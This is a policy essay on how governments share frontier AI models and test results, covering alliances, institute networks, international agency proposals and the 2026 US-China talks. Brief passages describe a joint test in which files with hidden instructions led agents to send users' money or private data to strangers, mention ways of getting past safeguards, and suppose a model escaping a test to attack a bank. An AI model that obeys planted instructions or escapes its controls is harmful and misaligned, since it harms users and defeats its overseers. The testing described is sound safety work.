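The British evidence is more mixed. In *Liberty & Others v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2015), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British intelligence agencies, examined the rules under which those agencies received Britons' messages from the NSA. It held that the arrangement had breached human rights law because the government had kept the contents of the rules secret. A parliamentary committee had said in July 2013 that warrants were in place, but the tribunal agreed with the claimants that this left a crucial point unclear, which was whether the rules required them.

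According to Bernal's *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others*, this was the first complaint against the intelligence services that the tribunal had upheld in its fifteen years. But the government had disclosed a summary of the rules during the case, and the tribunal ruled that this made the sharing lawful from then on. Simonsen (2015) called the outcome a "hollow victory" in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal and the rule of law*. The tribunal also accepted that Britain had never asked the Americans for raw intercepts without a warrant, which counts against the suspicion that Britain was using the NSA to evade its own law.

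The European Court of Human Rights later reached a similar view. In 2021 it unanimously condemned Britain's own bulk interception, but decided by 12 votes to 5 that the rules for requesting foreign intercepts had enough safeguards against evasion, according to its *UK surveillance regime* (2021). The court can bind Britain but not the United States, so in an AI club it could restrain an ally but not the host.

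Model access could create the same loophole. If American law forbade agencies to run a model on Americans' messages, a British agency with the same model could do it and send back the results. A capability report would not give Britain the means to do this. An agreement that provides deeper access should therefore forbid members to do for one another what their own laws prohibit, and let judges in each country check that members comply.

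#### People outside the club

Outsiders had the least protection. According to the tribunal's judgment, the American government publicly acknowledged that its Prism programme could collect the communications of non-Americans believed to be abroad. Britons were also foreigners under the law behind Prism, but their government, unlike Brazil's, had an understanding with Washington and could object if the Americans broke it.

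The NSA also had secret sharing pacts with at least 41 countries, according to Amnesty International's *Does your country share your data with the USA* (2015). Many governments beyond the Five Eyes therefore had something to lose by complaining about American surveillance. An AI club with several tiers of membership could give governments the same reason to stay silent, while sharing less than it would if it admitted them all to the top tier.

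### Remedies and why members might refuse them

#### Rotating outside members

The club could give one seat to a country from outside the alliance for two years at a time. If the members were about to use a model against outsiders and each of the four allies had a 5% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objected would be 19%. Replacing one ally with a country that had a 60% chance of objecting would raise this to 66%. The chance that a majority objected would still be below 1%, so the seat would add little protection unless its holder could act alone.

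Members would worry that a visiting country would take their secrets home or come under pressure from China. They could show it only capability reports and evidence of misuse, and withhold weights and safeguard details. Members might also pick only docile visitors, but a lottery among willing countries would prevent that. A visitor that was about to leave would have less to lose by publishing.

#### Duties to publish

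The club could publish its rules, and publish its findings after a fixed delay unless a majority voted to keep a particular finding secret. It would also publish the number of findings it had withheld. The British surveillance case suggests that governments can reveal more than they first admit, since the British government eventually disclosed its rules on intercepts without naming any targets.

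Members would object more to publishing findings, which could embarrass them, break promises to developers or help attackers. Delaying publication would help with flaws that someone can repair, but not with a finding that stays dangerous, such as a reliable way to get weapons advice from a model whose weights are already public.

#### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

Benefit-sharing gives non-members some of the gains from AI, such as cheap access, computing power or money, while power-sharing gives them a vote, a right to inspect, or a technology that changes their position relative to the host. A subsidised model might help a clinic in Ethiopia a great deal, but it would give Ethiopia no more influence over how the American government used the same model.

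Even cheap access is not simple to provide. Clare and colleagues calculated that a month of moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 at early 2025 prices, or 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia and 9% in India. Prices were falling quickly, but about a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access.

Benefits can also make recipients easier to control. A country that runs its hospitals on a donated model may keep quiet for fear of losing it, and outsiders would then have the same problem as the allies. Clare and colleagues suggest starting with digital infrastructure and specialised tools for tasks such as farming and health care. These carry less risk of misuse, and the host would find it hard to take back infrastructure such as fibre-optic cables.

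They also suggest "sharing governance", meaning giving poorer countries a real part in writing the agreements. Members are likely to resist this most when AI matters most to their security. Members could instead promise to share power later, but outsiders would have good reason to doubt the promise, because a club with a large enough lead would no longer need anything from them.

Members might accept a narrower right sooner. Any country whose networks a member's model had attacked could demand a report on what the model did and whether it could do it again. Members would probably agree to this for accidents, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face. They would be much less willing if one of their own intelligence services had carried out the attack.

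## Two-party agreements compared with multilateral bodies

A foreign government can get access to American models without joining a group of allies, as Britain's AISI does through its own agreements with developers. At the other extreme, dozens of countries could sign a treaty and set up an organisation with its own inspectors. The options in between are agreements between two institutes, networks of institutes, and joint bodies that test models for all their members.

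### Five forms of access

An agreement between a developer and one government is the quickest to make, because only two parties have to consent. AISI was testing an unreleased Anthropic model about seven months after the British government launched the institute. Such an agreement also allows the deepest access, because a developer is more willing to switch off its safeguards for a few testers it knows. But a small country has little to offer a developer in return and may lack the staff to run the tests.

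An agreement between two institutes mostly provides second-hand information. Under the memorandum of April 2024, AISI passed its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the American institute within about three months. Unless the receiving institute also gets the model, it learns only what the developer allows the other institute to pass on.

A network lets more institutes take part, but they can share only what every member may see. A joint testing body would employ its own testers, receive models from developers and report to all its members. No such body exists for frontier models. A treaty organisation would have a legal right to information, so developers could not withdraw its access.

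The entries for the last two forms in the table are estimates.

| Form | Speed | Depth of access | Secrecy | Who can end it | Small states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and one government | Months | Up to models without safeguards | Strong | Either party | Rarely |
| Two institutes | Months | Test results, sometimes a joint test | Strong | Either government | If they have useful skills |
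| Network of institutes | Months to start, years to agree on methods | Methods and shared tests | Weak | Each member can leave | A few |
| Joint testing body | Years | Deep, if developers trust every member | As good as its least careful member | Developers or members | Yes |
| Treaty organisation | Years or decades | Whatever the treaty grants | Strict rules but many recipients | Each member can withdraw | Yes |

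The host state can interfere with all five, since it has legal power over the developers. It can stop a voluntary agreement with a quiet request, as it did in September 2026. To stop a treaty inspection, it would have to break or withdraw from the treaty, and the other members would notice.

### Fifty agreements or fifteen

Suppose ten governments want access to the models of five developers. If each government signs with each developer, they need 10 × 5 = 50 agreements. If the governments create a common body, each government signs once to join it and the body signs once with each developer, for a total of 10 + 5 = 15 agreements. An eleventh government would add five agreements under the first arrangement but only one under the second.

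The gap widens if the governments also want to exchange their results. Ten governments form 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs, so a separate agreement for each pair would bring the total to 95. A common body could circulate the results and would still need only 15 agreements.

A multilateral body would also save developers time. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield expects that companies will not want to arrange access separately for every institute or wait through repeated tests that produce the same evidence. However, the saving is small when few governments can do the testing. With two governments, a multilateral body would only reduce the number of agreements from ten to seven.

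The count also treats every agreement as equally hard to reach. An agreement that must satisfy ten governments' secrecy laws will take longer than one between Anthropic and AISI, and the slowest government will delay the others.

A common body would also lose some of the trust that makes deep access possible. Anthropic might show AISI a reliable way past its safeguards because it has worked with AISI's staff for years. If Anthropic had to give all ten governments the same material, it would probably offer only what it was willing to show the one it trusted least. The body could give its more trusted members more information, but the club objection would then arise again for the others.

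Vetoes are another drawback of multilateral bodies. If all ten members must approve a finding before the body can publish it, and each independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, the body would publish only about 60% of its findings (0.95^10). AISI can publish without asking other governments. A majority vote would avoid most of these vetoes, but a government that could be outvoted might share fewer secrets.

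If the five companies are American, the White House would need to contact only those five to cut off access, whether the foreign governments sign separate agreements or join a multilateral body. Separate agreements leave no single body for the host state to pressure, but all fifty would run through the same five companies.

### The international network of institutes

The closest thing to a common body is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten institutes and government offices launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its 2024 mission statement describes the members as technical organisations. The network's published work is mainly about how to test AI, and its tests do not cover how governments use AI.

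#### The joint tests

In its first joint test, a pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran one model through two testing programs, Britain's Inspect and the Moonshot program used by Singapore (unrelated to the Chinese company of that name). The members then compared their methods and discussed how these had affected the results.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. The test examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). It also compared human graders with AI systems that grade other models' answers (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

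The third test, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, in English and eight other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. One task asked an agent to create a fake identity and apply for a US social security number. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money or private data to a stranger.

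The larger model passed an average of 46% of the tasks, from about 33% to 57% depending on the language, and the smaller one averaged 23%. The best results in the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that models are harder to keep safe when they can take actions.

The pass rates measure more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on some tasks, could not work the tools. Each model was tested on only 156 tasks per language, so a 46% pass rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Differences of a few points between languages therefore mean very little.

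The AI graders disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. This is a warning for small institutes that hope to save money by using AI graders.

Britain led the other part of the exercise, on hacking. Three members ran those tests: the EU AI Office, AISI and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They ran two open models through public hacking challenges to find out which test settings change the results.

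Seah and colleagues withhold the names of all the models because the exercise was meant to improve testing methods. A government could learn from it how to test an agent in its own language, but not whether a particular American model was dangerous.

Small states had a real part in the work. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and supplied expertise in Kiswahili. The United States is missing from the lists of participants in the second and third tests. It may have had practical reasons, but its absence shows that a host state can belong to a network without joining its tests.

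#### A new name and a narrower purpose

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They dropped the word "safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. Britain became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which links the name change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

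The narrower purpose may have helped keep the United States in the group. An administration that rejects global control of AI can still agree on how to count a model's correct answers. But agreeing on methods does not oblige it to share its own test results with anyone.

All ten members were still in the network in July 2026, when it met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guidance. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is meant for private testers as well as governments. It covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. It builds on an American standards document, so the United States has had some influence on the methods even without joining every test. The members plan to work on agents next.

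In a separate paper, Canada's institute says testers should be open about their aims and methods but withhold material that could help an attacker, such as data on biological weapons or details of how they got past a model's safeguards. A common body would need a similar rule and would also have to decide who may see the withheld material.

Developers released several generations of models in the 20 months the network took to produce its first guidance. The network's published accounts do not describe members giving one another unreleased models or secret results. A government still depends on its own agreements to get these.

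### Belfield's international agency

Belfield proposes to build something stronger from the network, an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would set safety standards, check that countries and companies follow them, and help members share the benefits of AI. Belfield lays out five stages:

- national institutes test the leading models
- the network sets up secure ways to exchange information
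- governments agree on common standards at AI summits
- the agency begins to monitor compliance
- inspectors try out audits of data centres

The institutes would exchange quite sensitive information, such as the planned start date of a company's training run or a collection of a model's dangerous answers. They would share test results confidentially with partners and probably publish a redacted version. They could also specialise, with one studying biological risks and another studying models' internal workings.

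The agency would monitor the largest computing clusters without seeing what they were computing. Cryptographic checks could show that a set of chips was not running a secret training job. Any visiting inspectors might examine only a few randomly chosen chips to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring. This would protect trade secrets much better than handing over a model.

An agency that checks training would miss most misuse by the host state. A government could use an approved model to search its citizens' messages and still pass every check. The agency is better suited to discovering a secret project, and doing so could give other governments early warning of a monopoly.

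Belfield admits that inspections could take a long time to arrange. Countries founded the IAEA in 1957, but its model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s. Belfield thinks the AI agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. The plan also depends on frontier training requiring huge, visible clusters. If developers learned to spread training over many small sites, or to train good models with far fewer chips, inspectors would have much more trouble detecting it.

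To persuade countries to join, Belfield suggests a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would sell advanced chips only to states that met the agency's standards. This would put much more pressure on a country such as Saudi Arabia, which has to import these chips, than on the United States, which designs most of them and leads the existing export controls.

The nuclear comparison has a similar weakness. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, while the five nuclear powers it recognises choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency that copied this arrangement could inspect the host states only where they allowed it.

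### A project led by the United States

Belfield's other main proposal is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would build frontier AI together. The allies would contribute money, chips, researchers and energy. In return, their citizens could use the models through a central service, or licensed organisations in each country could hold copies of the weights.

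The partners would have to tell one another when a training run would start, how long it would last, how much computing power it needed and what data it used. A partner would therefore learn more, and earlier, than AISI does from testing a finished model. The partners could also send rivals a censored version of the risk assessments to show that they were not preparing a surprise attack.

The United States would make the decisions. Belfield expects it to notify or consult the allies but not give them a formal vote. They could still complain or withdraw their support. Belfield compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, in which the partners' contributions affect how much technology they receive and how soon they get the aircraft.

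Belfield ranks this allied project against a purely private one and one run by the American government alone. The allied project comes first on five of seven criteria, including resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, not measurements. The ranking for misuse depends heavily on the allies' ability to leave. The computing clusters would be on American soil and the American government would control security, so an ally that left after the first few years could not take the hardware with it, and its threat to withdraw would be strongest before it had paid.

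In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a looser form of American leadership, a US-led coalition to set AI rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). A coalition that only wrote rules would cost far less than a joint project, but it might not give its members any models.

### The Oxford blueprint

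In a blueprint published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle powers pool their computing power, researchers and data to build their own frontier models without the United States. They use the term "bridge powers" for countries with substantial AI skills but too few resources to keep up alone.

The members would regularly share their research findings. They would also need rules for industrial secrets, because leading developers keep their methods secret and seldom patent them. The founders could give every member equal rights to use the models, or give more to those that had contributed more. Countries that did not want full membership could join as research partners, and core members could withhold from them any information that affected national security.

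The blueprint argues that several members with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold a model from the rest of the world. That is plausible, but the members would also have invested billions in the model and might want to protect their advantage. They would become host states themselves, so their citizens and neighbours would need some way to check how the members used the model.

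If the project worked, it would do more against an American monopoly than any sharing agreement, because the US government could not take the models back. But it might not have enough computing power to succeed. According to figures in the blueprint, the United States had computing clusters equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. The EU plans five large centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, but the United States is also adding capacity, and American companies would supply most of the European chips.

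The blueprint also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China. The project could try to recruit all of them, but the figure includes people who were born in those countries and may work for American companies, so it doesn't show how many the project could expect to get.

Even a model somewhat behind the frontier would give members a fallback if the United States cut them off. It would also help their experts judge what American models could probably do, though not how American agencies were using them.

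### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a more radical proposal, would put most of the world's frontier computing power under one international organisation. The organisation would develop AI in a few closely watched facilities and let member states use it for approved purposes. Its early structure would resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, with a strong executive that the members' representatives could dismiss.

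The organisation would monitor everything its AI systems sent to or received from the outside world, and share technologies the AI invented with all members. This goes much further than sharing capability reports. If American officials used the organisation's AI to draw up a list of protesters, the monitors could see it.

The members would not have to trust the organisation to act on what it saw, because a minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off the computing hardware remotely. In a body of ten countries, any three could stop an American project, and the United States could not veto them. As a last resort, a state could attack a facility with missiles, so the organisation would build its facilities far from cities.

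This is the only one of the four proposals that deals directly with misuse by a host government, but it also requires the most from that government. The United States would have to give up control of its most valuable computers and let foreigners see its intelligence work, although it has so far been unwilling even to publish the framework for its own tests. Three members could also threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated trade dispute, and a missile strike on a data centre might start the kind of war the strategy is supposed to prevent.

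### The Manchester Compact and Britain's offer

Prime Minister Burnham's Manchester Compact is much more modest. When AISI's warning letter appeared on 30 November 2026, he said he would seek agreement on the compact's four guardrails during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office added that AISI would publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December.

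Two of the guardrails, openness by developers and checks by independent experts, concern information. The announcement does not specify which country's experts would do the checking, so the United States could accept the wording and insist that its own institute do all of it. Britain would then gain nothing from the guardrail on expert checks.

American resistance was clear before Burnham named the compact. On 1 September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. G20 representatives, including China's, then approved American-backed guidelines that favoured flexible rules, according to *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026) from Moveable Feed, a commentator's newsletter. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so the United States could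 block the compact, or sign it and later ignore it.

On 22 September, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham had presented Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. Two days later, news broke that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. Because the United States can so easily cut off Britain's access, Britain is in a weak position to press it for concessions.

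Reactions to the compact have focused on whether the great powers will join. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead the effort but needs both the United States and China. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" and notes internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. A coalition without the United States could agree on how its members would share test results and incident reports, but it could not make an American developer supply them.

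Members of Parliament are also pressing for stronger domestic oversight, but the government intends to seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The delay leaves AISI without the legal power to demand a model, and if the talks fail, Britain will have no agreement and still no dedicated AI law.

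A March report by Chatham House (2026) suggests that failure is likely in the short term. It attributes the deadlock in AI governance to the United States and China putting national advantage ahead of cooperation, and advises governments and companies to prepare now for an AI crisis that might change their interests. On that view, the compact could be useful even if the G20 rejects it in 2027, because governments would have a draft ready if a crisis made them want one.

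Burnham's other offer needs no G20 agreement. He said he was opening AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries to help make frontier models safe. AISI could train foreign testers, help them use its software, or test a model that another government was thinking of buying. A country without its own institute could get help within months.

This would, in effect, make AISI the centre of the system. In the earlier example, AISI would need five agreements with developers and nine with the other governments. The total of 14 is one fewer than a common body would need, and the developers would have to trust only one institute with their unreleased models.

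However, the nine other governments would depend on what Britain chose to pass on, and they would lose their source if the White House cut AISI off again.

The announcement does not say whether other countries would receive AISI's findings on unreleased American models. AISI probably could not promise that without the developers' consent, because they share those models in confidence. It could ask them for permission to send other governments a short warning when it finds a serious danger, without revealing how the model works or how to get past its safeguards.

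## Sharing with rival states and the risk of arming them

An ally may keep quiet about American abuses to keep receiving American help. China has much less help to lose, so it may be more willing to speak up. But it is also the country best able to turn what it learns into a stronger model or a better attack, so most sharing plans leave it out.

### Why inform a rival

China would be an obvious target if the American government misused AI abroad, so it has a strong motive to look for misuse and object to it. It does not rely on American forces for its defence, and it can retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons. Within weeks it suspended them in a truce under which the United States also paused some of its own restrictions. The Dutch did not win similar concessions with their chip-making machines.

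Chinese objections would do less to protect Americans. The Chinese government watches its own citizens closely, so few American voters would trust its complaints about surveillance in the United States. A president could even use those complaints to discredit critics at home.

Informing a rival might also prevent a war. A government that cannot tell how far ahead its opponent is may assume the worst, and might attack before the lead becomes unbeatable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* gives examples of Cold War rivals sharing information for their own safety. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon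 secrets. The later Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, with sensors limited to an agreed resolution.

Reliable tests can also correct exaggerated fears about AI. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 drew wide attention online because it seemed to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as an agent. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) called China's progress one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. When AISI tested GLM-5.2, it found the model about as good at hacking as the older Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Hacking is only part of what an agent can do, but an American official who had seen the results would have had less reason to panic.

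### When news of a lead makes things worse

Information that calms one side can alarm the other. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and this fear helped drive a large American build-up. By September 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few. The next month a senior Pentagon official described America's superiority in a public speech, and Soviet leaders learned from it that their bluff had failed. In 1962 they secretly sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think one motive was to make up for their weakness in long-range missiles.

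Whether a disclosure helps depends on what the rival already fears. Suppose a rival will attack the host's data centres if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the host is about to gain a decisive lead. The host then gives the rival an accurate report, and the rival believes it.

| The rival's estimate before the report | Chance of attack without the report | Chance of attack with the report |
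|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% |

The frightened rival would have attacked anyway, so the report can only help. The relaxed rival would have done nothing, so the report can only hurt. (The last column assumes that the rival's first estimate was about right.)

If a host released only the reassuring reports, the rival would soon take silence as a sign of a large lead. To reassure anyone, the host would have to promise to release reports on a fixed schedule, whatever they showed.

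China looks more like the relaxed rival, at least in public. Before the two presidents met in September 2026, Chinese state media and commentators said the United States wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. They also expected further American restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. This is weak evidence of how China would react to a secret American breakthrough, since it may be more worried than it appears in public. But it suggests China might respond to bad news by working harder rather than attacking.

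Theft would take fewer resources than a race or an attack. A report that one American company had a far better model than the rest would show foreign spies where to look. A rival that could not steal the model might try to sabotage the data centre that ran it. The host could reduce both risks by describing the most advanced American model without naming its developer.

### What a rival gains from each kind of disclosure

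A rival that learns something is possible has more reason to try it. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and hid most of the model's reasoning steps from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which got similar scores on many tests. DeepSeek may have been developing it anyway, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's announcement helped. Companies advertise such advances to win customers, so sharing a report with governments gives away this kind of information only if the model is still secret.

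A rival that sees the host's test scores learns how far ahead the host is and in which abilities, but the scores do not improve the rival's own models. The tests themselves might, because a developer that can measure a dangerous ability can tell which changes to its model increase that ability. Testers also develop ways to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use these on its own models. A host that wanted to inform a rival could therefore share scores on dangerous abilities but keep the tests and testing methods private.

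A rival with ordinary access can use the model within the limits of its safeguards and can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. A Brookings commentary calls distillation an important problem but argues that it cannot by itself explain how close Kimi K3 came to the best American models. It gives much of the credit to Chinese talent and resources. If that is right, cutting off access would slow Chinese developers but not stop them.

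Official access to a public model would help a rival government little, because a determined government can probably open accounts through front companies. Early access to an unreleased model would help it more, and access to a version without safeguards would help even more.

Safeguard details are the hardest to justify sharing, because they would help a rival get past the filters on the host's public models. But sharing the general design of a good filter might help the host. If Chinese companies used it to stop terrorists from getting weapons advice, Americans would be safer too, much as they were safer when Soviet weapons had better locks. The filter would work best on models that run on the developer's servers, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

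### Research that rivals could share

American and Chinese researchers already work together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. Government cooperation has been much thinner, according to *In Which Areas*, which asks which safety research rivals could do together without too much danger. It considers four risks:

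- the research makes AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways
- it helps the rival to catch up
- it exposes other sensitive information, such as weak points in a country's power grid
- it gives the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software

The paper applies these risks to four areas of research.

| Area | Example of joint work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
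| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A state may push for standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | The rival may misuse the cluster or tamper with it |
| Evaluation | Testing models for hacking ability | The rival may learn how to bring out and measure that ability |

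The paper concludes that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals. Verification can be limited to confirming a claim one side has already made. For instance, if an American company declared the size of a training run, a check could confirm the figure without revealing how the company trained the model. One side could still build in a hidden flaw that lets it cheat, but developing the system in public and rewarding people who find flaws would make that harder.

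Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, so they need not reveal secrets. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, has already published safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed. These could be compared with the commitments companies made in Seoul.

The paper does not rule out working together on infrastructure and evaluation. General testing software, such as Britain's Inspect, and tests for false or biased content carry little risk. Joint hacking tests are much more sensitive because they can expose both the model and the testers' methods.

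The authors made these judgements about risk and did not try to estimate the benefits. China would also learn very little about host-state misuse from sharing in the safest areas. An agreed definition of an incident, for example, would not reveal that American agencies were using a model to break into Chinese networks. Verification could do more to ease the fear of a secret lead, but only at data centres the host had declared.

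### What a disclosure is worth when the lead is short

AISI's finding that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months comes from two measurements. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because there were fewer of them, and says its tests probably underestimate the open models slightly. Lyptus Research, using different tasks, put the gap at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

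A lead of a few months can make a big difference. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of g months lets the leading model complete tasks 2^(g/4.7) times as long, which is 1.8 times for a four-month lead and 2.8 times for a seven-month lead. Newer models have beaten the trend. If the doubling time fell to three months, a seven-month lead would mean tasks five times as long.

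A short lead can be an argument for secrecy. If a disclosure saves a rival one month of work, it uses up a fifth of a five-month lead but only about 4% of a two-year lead.

A short lead over a rival can also be an argument for sharing, because a secret the rival will discover in five months is not worth much. Whether this outweighs the argument for secrecy depends on how long the disclosure stays useful. A capability report describes one model, and the rival may soon have a similar one. A training method could speed up every model the rival builds afterwards, so it could shorten the lead permanently. The United States would risk much less by giving China a report on a released model than by giving it the method used to train that model.

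Defenders also need the gap, which AISI describes as a window for people with the best closed models to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If the window is five months and the American government has sole access to a new model for the first 30 days, its allies lose about a fifth of it. That makes early sharing with allies more urgent, even if China gets nothing.

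A four-to-seven-month gap also suggests that an American monopoly on any particular hacking ability would not last long. But the measurement covers only released models, and the best unreleased American model may be further ahead. In April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI does not predict whether open models will match them as quickly. Kimi K3's overall hacking score in July was still less than half the average for leading American models.

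### The American–Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China began talking about AI safety during a dispute. In the summer of 2026, the United States was threatening to sanction Chinese AI companies and China was promising to retaliate, according to Semafor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

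Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, set up a channel for reporting incidents, and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). During the visit, news broke of the White House's request to keep new models from AISI. The two policies are consistent, because the channel would give China news of accidents but not access to models. But they show that a host state may find it easier to promise to warn a rival about accidents than to let an ally test new models.

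On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). General advice on how to run a fair test would fall under protocols, which are safer to share, but advice on measuring hacking or weapons skills would be much riskier.

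The alert channel still lacked public rules a week later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, that would presumably require an alert. The United States would surely not report an attack that its own intelligence agencies had ordered. It is less clear whether it would have to report an escape that the model's developer had stopped in time.

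The channel might still prevent a war. If a runaway American model attacked Chinese networks, American officials could use the channel to tell China that the military was not responsible. China would have to decide whether to believe them, because a government that had attacked deliberately could say the same thing. A record of honest warnings about smaller incidents would make them more believable.

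Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than an agreement of November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not explain how either country would check that the other was complying.

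The talks have clear limits. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. An administration that holds this view will probably share only information that it thinks will not narrow the lead.

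### China as a second host state

China's nearest equivalent to AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it presented at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The association is a network of universities, laboratories and government think tanks rather than a single testing institute, and so far it seems mainly to have represented China in discussions abroad. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both builds models and studies their risks. If CAISI sent the association details of its tests, those details might therefore reach people who could use them to improve a Chinese model. A small government office with no developers on its staff would be a safer recipient.

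Chinese officials and companies have generally seen AI as a manageable technology whose benefits outweigh its risks. Business Report's *The US and China diverge on how best to manage AI’s growing risks* finds that this view is changing as Chinese companies approach the frontier. They also have more to protect, and on 16 October 2026 the Chinese government published a draft list of 40 more technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI.

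China's proposed export bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. They also cover AI agents that serve national defence, core government work and critical information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. Foreign governments would most want to know about these systems if they suspected the Chinese state of misusing AI. The United States keeps its own military systems just as private. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

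China's draft controls treat some online services differently from transfers of technology, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). Foreigners could therefore use many Chinese models over the internet without China treating this as an export. On this point, the draft would restrict foreign testers less than the American export order of June 2026 did.

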